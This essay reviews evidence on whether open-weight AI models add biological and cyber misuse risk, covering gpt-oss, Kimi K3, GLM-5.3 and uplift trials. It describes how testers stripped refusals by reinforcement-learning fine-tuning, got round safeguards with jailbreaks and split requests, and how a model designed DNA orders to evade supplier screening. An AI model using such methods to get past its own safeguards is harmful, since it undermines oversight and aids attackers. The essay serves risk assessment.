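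Anthropic asked R1 only for information that is hard to find through search engines or in textbooks, so it was testing marginal risk. But it published neither the questions nor the scores, so nobody else could check how hard the information was to find. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, R1's developer. Amodei's account is good evidence that R1 lacked refusals, and his view that R1 was not yet dangerous fits the 2024 papers fairly well.

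DeepSeek published its own safety results for R1 in September 2025, about eight months after releasing the weights, in the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A supplement covers public and in-house safety benchmarks, several languages, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, comparable to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It rated safety higher when a separate system screens inputs and outputs, but people who run the weights themselves can leave that system out.

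DeepSeek also acknowledged a risk that such benchmarks do not capture. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) summarises DeepSeek's point that better reasoning makes misuse more feasible in practice if users can still jailbreak the model, and that further fine-tuning can weaken its protections. This is a reason to measure how much more a jailbroken or retrained R1 could do than earlier models. The comparison with GPT-4o did not measure this, because it tested how the models respond to requests for harmful content.

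### gpt-oss: training a model to be dangerous

OpenAI took up that question before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises developers for estimating harm from how often the released model refuses unsafe requests, and cites the Llama 3 and Gemma papers as examples. That is a little unfair to Meta, which had also run its uplift studies. But the objection to refusal tests is sound, because a determined attacker will change the model before using it.

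The OpenAI researchers therefore gave gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, further training intended to make it as dangerous as possible, as such an attacker might. They called this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They did not publish the altered weights.

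They first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI wrote that it gave more weight to "differential harm" than in earlier releases because it could do little about an open-weight model after release. Differential harm, the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology, is the same as marginal risk. The open-weight baselines were Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and R1-0528 (DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1), and the closed baseline was o3. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from the public version through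 jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

#### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to make better use of a web browser while answering. They also trained it on public and internal sets of biology questions, and on finding mistakes that o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. They had noticed early on that the model trailed human experts most at finding faults in protocols.

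They then ran four tests of their own. The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with the baselines.

| Test | Task | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
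| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining what went wrong in unpublished protocols | Significantly better | Worse |

The Gryphon test shows why refusals are a poor guide to capability. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, but the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in protocols, the fine-tuned version stayed below the expert baseline of 54% despite the extra training.

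SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a browser.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. The TroubleshootingBench result fits that conclusion least well. Scientists with PhDs wrote the test's questions from protocols they had used themselves and that could not be found online, so the models could not have memorised the answers. It is also the test closest to practical laboratory work, which Bommasani and colleagues had thought was the real obstacle for attackers. Even before the malicious training, gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models on it. This is only one test, designed by OpenAI, with 52 protocols and three questions on each.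 Still, Wallace and colleagues also call the added capability "minimal", and "small" seems fairer.

They also checked whether removing dangerous material from the training data had helped. OpenAI had filtered the data for hazardous content and roughly halved several biology datasets. After the same fine-tuning, gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Tse and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering and cite later studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning much better. The two findings are compatible, because about half of the data in those biology datasets remained in gpt-oss's training.

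#### Cybersecurity

The cyber tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player exploits a weakness in a system to find hidden text. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 of them and kept a separate professional-level set for the final test. They also tested the model on five simulated computer networks, where it had to carry out a sequence of steps like a real intruder.

The training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but the rise was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

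Wallace and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Much of the gain in biology had come from removing refusals and adding a browser. In the cyber tests, gpt-oss had never refused, and the browser was nearly useless. The fine-tuned model did not open it in 74% of attempts and got helpful information from it in only 4%. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early.

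An attacker can also try again after failing. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably attract attention long before then.

### What the gpt-oss study could establish

The study's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models addresses marginal risk, because it measures what the release adds. The comparison with o3 mainly places gpt-oss on an absolute scale. OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 to be below that level, so a model generally weaker than o3 was probably below it too. But in July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating a newer closed model,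 ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

The marginal-risk argument depends heavily on timing. Kimi K2, the open-weight model that matched gpt-oss on the Tacit Knowledge test, was less than a month old when gpt-oss was released, and Qwen3 Thinking was even newer. Both came out too late for SecureBio's tests, in which gpt-oss outperformed R1-0528, the only open-weight model used for comparison. If OpenAI had released the same weights at the start of July, it would have had a weaker case that they added little risk.

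Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually bring open-weight models to a high level of danger without any single release being a clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's use of the High threshold partly addresses this problem, because the threshold stays fixed when the baseline changes.

Two other choices in the study affect its estimate of marginal risk in opposite directions. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. This treats the closed model's safeguards as worthless, much as Bommasani and colleagues had argued in 2023, and so understates the added risk if those safeguards do stop some attackers.

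The study also tested models rather than people. Without an equivalent of Meta's control group, it cannot show how much more a novice would gain from gpt-oss than from a search engine. Of the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues proposed, OpenAI covered the threat, the evidence of marginal risk and the uncertainties reasonably well, but did little on existing defences or how easily they could adapt. Wallace and colleagues state that they were not making a final determination of the risk.

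Even with these gaps, the study is much more useful than a table of refusal rates. The researchers named their baselines, gave the model's attackers a substantial budget and published some results that were unfavorable to OpenAI. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, although SecureBio took part in the biology tests and the evaluation group METR gave feedback.

### Did later developers follow suit?

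In a framework that the Beijing organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, Tse and colleagues treat worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. They cite the gpt-oss study as an example and Kapoor and colleagues for the comparison with existing tools and closed models. They also call for new tests whenever a developer makes a material change, for example to the training methods or to the model's use of tools. But the framework dates from November 2026, after most of the releases it would have covered, and Tse and colleagues concede that most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with baselines.

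#### Kimi K3

Two government bodies made such a comparison for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They compared K3 with GLM-5.2, which they called the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, and with leading closed models whose outer safeguards they had switched off.

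ExploitBench has 41 tasks that involve turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% on it, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 of the tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best closed models.

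By those averages, K3 extended what open-weight models could do but remained well behind closed ones. In one of its ten attempts, it completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders, and the attackers started with access to it. Even so, an attacker who can easily retry may care more about the one success than about the average.

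UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary, and it was narrower than OpenAI's. It covered only cyber capability, relied on a few tests, and did not report any attempt to train K3 to be more dangerous. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so there were few refusals to remove, but extra training might have improved its skills. The assessment was timely, though, appearing four days before the planned release of K3's weights. CAISI had published its report on GLM-5.2 three weeks after that model's weights were released.

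#### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed the time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company increased the model's post-training, the stage after initial training on large amounts of data.

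Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's cyber capabilities, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, describe a staged release in which selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, more users then got access through Z.ai's own service, and the weights were released once the safety evaluations were complete.

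A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia is not disinterested, given its work with Z.ai, but the delay did depart from how DeepSeek released R1.

The test results are less clear. The model card contains many capability scores but no safety results. It does not describe any attempt at malicious fine-tuning or cover biology. Z.ai said that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers tested the model a month after its release and got past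 its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. The researchers work for a competitor, but their result fits what OpenAI had found about how easily refusal training can be removed.

Z.ai published most of what a reader needs for a rough marginal-risk comparison, although it presented the figures as achievements. One of its benchmarks, ExploitGym, has 869 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. With a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 130, compared with 70 for Kimi K3 and 39 for GLM-5.2. Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 120, Claude Fable 5 solved 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293. So GLM-5.3 solved nearly twice as many tasks as the best earlier open-weight model in the comparison. OpenAI had justified releasing gpt-oss by arguing that existing open-weight models were about as capable, but Z.ai's own figures would not have supported that argument for GLM-5.3's cyber capability.

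GLM-5.3 also gives reason to doubt that malicious fine-tuning reveals a model's worst case. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the entire improvement to post-training. GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many exploitation tasks, a far larger gain than OpenAI got from its cyber training of gpt-oss. The comparison is loose, because Z.ai started from a much stronger model and had a developer's full resources, which OpenAI's imagined attacker lacked. Even so, an estimate of GLM-5.2's worst case based on a modest round of extra training could have missed most of what its base model could do.

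#### Amazon Ergo

Amazon had assessed the risks of closed models before it published the weights of Ergo in December 2026. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) used benchmarks, expert testers and uplift studies to evaluate Nova Premier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that external reviewers considered this later closed model safe to release with refusal training, content filters and continuous monitoring in place. That conclusion does not automatically apply to an open-weight model, because people can run it without the filters or monitoring.

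Amazon's announcement (2026) compares Ergo with open-weight and closed models on coding and office-style tasks. These comparisons give only indirect evidence about misuse, but they help show how thorough a risk assessment Ergo needed. Tse and colleagues want standardised evaluations for open-weight models that match the closed frontier, and much lighter checks for those well below it. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On a private set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4, behind Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3) and GPT-6 Astra (80.8). Ergo would need the standardised evaluations if judged by DeepSWE, but might need only the lighter checks if judged by Amazon's tasks.

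## Did open-weight models make biological attacks easier?

The marginal-risk papers questioned whether language models help people carry out biological attacks, because the information was already public and the hard part was the laboratory work, which requires materials, equipment and skill. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in a footnote that access to information "might not be a major barrier", and that stronger interventions might be possible at later stages of an attack.

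Researchers can test both claims. If models only repeat public information, people using them should plan an attack no better than people using a search engine. If laboratory work is the real obstacle, well-informed novices should still fail at it. Evidence since 2024 has weakened the first claim and mostly supported the second. But the best laboratory evidence comes from tests of closed models from mid-2025, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are much more capable.

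### The two studies behind the 2024 footnote

Kapoor and colleagues cited two experiments, both published in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, describes one of them. Twelve teams of three people played attackers, each team in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Eight specialists in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

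The plans averaged 3.52 points without a model and 3.30 with one. The p-value was 0.64, so chance could easily explain the difference. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The study had only four plans in its internet-only group, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. A team's make-up also seemed to matter more than its tools. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with other backgrounds, all with a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models and came last and third from last of all fifteen. The third was skilled at jailbreaking and came first, but mainly because its members had read the scientific literature carefully.

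One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. But refusals alone don't explain why the models failed to help, since the teams using the model that refused less scored slightly lower. If refusals did explain it, the result would apply less to open-weight models, whose users can remove refusals.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment with 50 biologists and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse requests. Everyone completed five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but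 OpenAI warned that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects.

Kapoor and colleagues cited the lack of a significant difference but left out OpenAI's own interpretation that GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. But OpenAI also noticed that participants found detailed papers on dangerous agents more easily than it had expected, which supports the claim that the information was already public.

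In March, Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody should treat the two studies as conclusive, given their limitations. That seems right, because they were reasonable evidence against a dramatic effect from 2023 models but weak evidence against a moderate one. They also tested only written work, so they could not show whether a model helps someone in a laboratory.

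### Models against expert biologists

Newer tests measure more than factual knowledge. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many of them about why an experiment went wrong, and excludes overtly hazardous material. In April 2026 SecureBio gave the test to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken it. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had outscored all the experts.

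Open-weight models also outscored the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on four of SecureBio's tests. The table shows the percentage scores of the best of them and of GPT-5.5. The expert figures are SecureBio's reference points, based on average or median scores.

| Test | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model |
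|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, questions without images | 21.1 | – | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31 | 64.7 | 61.0 (Beam) |
| Molecular biology | 33 | 56.2 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology, free-form answers | 14 | 53.2 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |

The table omits GPT-5.5's 52.0% on virology because that score includes questions with images, which Reflection AI left out. In the other rows, the two organisations ran the tests separately and may have used different versions, so differences of a few points mean little.

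Strict grading helps explain the low expert scores. In the first three tests, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement and no others. A score of 21% therefore doesn't mean that a virologist is wrong four times out of five in the lab. But the models were graded by the same rule, and many of the experts had the advantage of answering only questions matched to their own field.

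All 13 models, including gpt-oss-120b, beat the expert reference on the pathogen and molecular biology tests, so an open-weight model that could outscore experts on those tests was available by August 2025. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, about three months after SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on one of the three comparable tests and fairly close to it on the other two. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead of closed models at around four months, apparently for capability in general.

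These results weaken the argument that models add little risk because the information was already public. Anyone can still read the papers and protocols, but a novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to search for, and a model that can diagnose the fault can help in a way that a search engine can't. The 2023 brief compared model outputs with Wikipedia, but advice from an experienced colleague is now a better comparison.

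There is less evidence on whether models help people obtain materials. In one of SecureBio's tests, a model has to design DNA orders that would get past a supplier's safety screening. Kimi K3 scored highest of the 13 models, at 46.2%. The test used only ten sequences and locally installed screening tools, and nobody ordered any DNA. Still, the result suggests that access to materials depends partly on knowledge, so a model might help there too. It also makes screening by DNA suppliers, one of the choke points that Bommasani and colleagues recommended, more important.

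### Do better answers lead to better plans?

A model that can answer a specialist's question may still be of little use to a novice who wouldn't think to ask it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that automated tests are broad and repeatable but capture little of the back-and-forth of real misuse, which requires experiments with people to measure.

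The largest planning study is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. It recruited 527 non-experts to plan fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Those assigned to biology had taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. Some participants had only a search engine, some had an unnamed pre-release model from the start, and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

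Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. By that rule, the model gave material uplift in the radiological scenario but not in biology. This makes the biology result more convincing than the null results of 2024, because the same method detected uplift elsewhere. The rule is strict, though, so a real but smaller improvement would not count.

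Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial with two open-weight models. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's points.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial had no group without a model, so it could not measure uplift directly, but a model can't have added much to a plan that earned no points. The person who scored 56 is more of a concern, because an attack needs only one capable person. With ten people in each group, nobody can tell whether that score came from luck, unusual talent or better use of the model.

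### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the laboratory argument directly. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic code.

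The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants got goals but no protocols, so they had to work out the method themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

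Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This supports the 2024 view of laboratory work. About 94% of the participants failed even though they had a fully equipped laboratory, the materials and weeks of paid time. The trial did not test obtaining the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to do first.

The trial is much less informative about how much models help. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

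Most of the partial results favoured the group with models. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight reduction in success and more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is suggestive at best.

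Some details suggest that there is no single laboratory barrier. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor and which the researchers had expected to be difficult. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, though they can't do much about poor manual technique.

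The trial tested only closed models, but it ran them without their safety classifiers, so the conditions were close to what an open-weight user would have. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss had done about as well on average in SecureBio's external tests as o3, one of the models in the trial. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to the best open-weight models of late 2025, but a poor one to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which came out a year after it ended.

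### Why closed developers classified their models as dangerous

Before the trial began, closed developers were already acting as though their models might help with biological attacks. The EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic described this as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed its danger threshold, but it could no longer rule that out.

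OpenAI followed within weeks. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's high-risk class. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as its first model in that class for biology. Heidecke was less worried about new kinds of weapon than about amateurs "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with", according to Futurism.

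OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that the company acted without proof because it did not think it "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. This is a sensible way to handle a rare and severe harm, but it makes the classification a decision about how much risk to accept, not a measurement of uplift. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial included Claude Opus 4, which had led Anthropic to tighten its protections. The trial found no significant effect on the main outcome, but it could not rule out a sizeable one, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. Still, the classification is not evidence that the model helps people build weapons.

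Reassuring labels call for the same caution. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", even though Beam had the highest score of the 13 models on the pathogen test. OpenAI's High category is a fixed threshold, whereas Reflection AI mainly asked whether Beam adds to what other open-weight models can already do, so the same model could be High under OpenAI's standard and Limited under Reflection AI's. Judging by test scores alone, the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 would probably get both ratings, because they come close to GPT-5.5, which is newer and more capable than ChatGPT Agent.

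### From a test score to an attack

The remaining dispute is over how well high scores on biology tests predict real-world danger. Even test developers see a gap between the two. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's central aim as moving from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it expands harmful capabilities.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the danger has already grown. They want benchmarks that measure how well a model can guide a user through the key elements of success, but warn that better benchmarks may not be enough to avoid a catastrophe. Later evidence gives their view serious support. A novice in a laboratory lacks someone to ask for help, and models now answer many of a novice's questions better than specialists do. The partial results of the laboratory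 trial lean towards a benefit from using models, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

The trials have also concentrated on novices, who may not be the people that models help most. A trained biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. GPT-5.5 tended to give high-level direction but withhold practical details. SecureBio's specialists thought this would probably limit how much it helped novices, but that it might still help experienced people find the critical steps. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, the biologists gained more than the students, although only the biologists had the version that didn't refuse. None of the trials described here compared trained biologists' laboratory work with and without a model.

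Sceptics can reply that people have already tried to predict laboratory success from test scores and failed. Leading models were outperforming experts on biology benchmarks before the trial began. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of those without. About 5% of those with models did. Anyone who argues from today's higher scores needs to explain why the same argument failed in the only test on this scale. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores didn't carry over to the laboratory because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while novices often don't know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

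The historical record also supports the sceptics. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering about 50 years, and the median number of deaths was zero. But almost nobody had an expert assistant during that period, so the record can't show how many past attackers would have succeeded with one.

The evidence up to 2025 favours the sceptics. No controlled study described here has found that language models had a significant effect on the main measure of success in biology, in either planning or laboratory work. The sceptics' case is weaker for the models of late 2026, because the only large laboratory trial used older models and could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. It seems more likely than not that a current open-weight model gives a novice some help with individual laboratory tasks. It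 is unknown whether that help is enough to turn a failed attack into a successful one.

By Kapoor and colleagues' standard, nobody has yet shown that open-weight models add to the risk of a biological attack. The most useful next experiment would repeat the laboratory trial using a 2026 open-weight model with its refusals removed, and would include some trained biologists. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

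## Did the low-risk verdict on finding software flaws survive?

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. That still looks right for Llama 2 and other models of its generation. The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for the open-weight models of late 2026, because one of them can build a working attack on a major web browser for about $1,000, and defenders' head start with the best tools lasts only months. It remains unclear whether attackers have gained more than defenders overall.

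### The reasoning of February 2024

Kapoor and colleagues began with tools that attackers and defenders had long used, including fuzzers, which feed odd input to a program until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for simulated break-ins. They also conceded that attackers have a built-in advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.

They then looked for evidence that open-weight models had increased the risk. They knew of no malicious user who had automated the search for flaws with one. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools that supposedly did this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open-weight models.

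In a test comparing open-weight with closed models, Llama 2 and ChatGPT were each shown the code behind a recently published vulnerability and asked what was wrong with it. Both identified a buffer overflow: the program copied data without checking that it would fit in the memory set aside for it, which can let an attacker run their own code. ChatGPT answered because checking code for flaws is ordinary work for a programmer. Even if the developer of a closed model read every request, it would struggle to tell an attacker from someone fixing their own software, so monitoring is less useful here than it is against child sexual abuse material, for example.

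The example is a weak test of ability because it used one known flaw in a short piece of code that someone had already picked out. Two models that do equally well on an easy test may perform very differently on a harder one, such as finding a flaw in a large program, where much of the work is finding the right few lines to look at.

Kapoor and colleagues expected language models to help defenders too. Researchers had already used them to extend OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing tool, and Google had added one to VirusTotal, its malware detection service. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, so they can watch at machine speed for signs of an attack.

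The verdict depended on the paper's stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best detection tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically.

### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

If the best tools are closed models, and their developers give defenders access first, the defenders' advantage lasts roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues did not tie defenders' better access to any particular lag.

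The most detailed measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

AISI first tested models on 70 narrow tasks, covering skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a program does without its source code, and cryptography. Of these, 18 suited a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 someone with one to three years' experience, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

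AISI then tested the models on The Last Ones, which it also used to test Kimi K3. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | About equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
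| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | About equal to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | About equal to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The lag seems to have narrowed by two or three months, although two models are weak evidence of a trend and AISI has not published the 2025 results in detail.

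The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. For the price of one Opus run on the network, an attacker could make about 71 runs with V4-Pro, but the extra runs help only if some get further than others.

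AISI listed several limits. It had not tried to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and it did not penalize models for setting off alarms. It gave the network results less weight because it had fewer networks than tasks. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. It also warned that the results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jump in closed ones.

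In the US, CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 using its own tests. It found the model's cyber capabilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cyber. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), used a cyber version of its capabilities index, on which Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Their estimate lies inside AISI's range, so the two don't really conflict. They come from different models and tests, and AISI's own two tests of GLM-5.2 were almost three months apart.

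On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of the closed model Claude Fable 5, according to Axios. But on ExploitGym, which requires working attacks, it solved only about half as many tasks as Fable 5. This evidence suggests that open-weight models have come closest to closed ones at finding flaws, the task the 2024 verdict was about. However, Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, so its CyberGym score may exaggerate how well it would do on unfamiliar software.

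### Who got the strongest closed models first?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). It gave the model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

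Fasano and colleagues treat the release of GLM-5.3 as the point when attackers got a similarly capable model. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, so by that measure the head start lasted 143 days.

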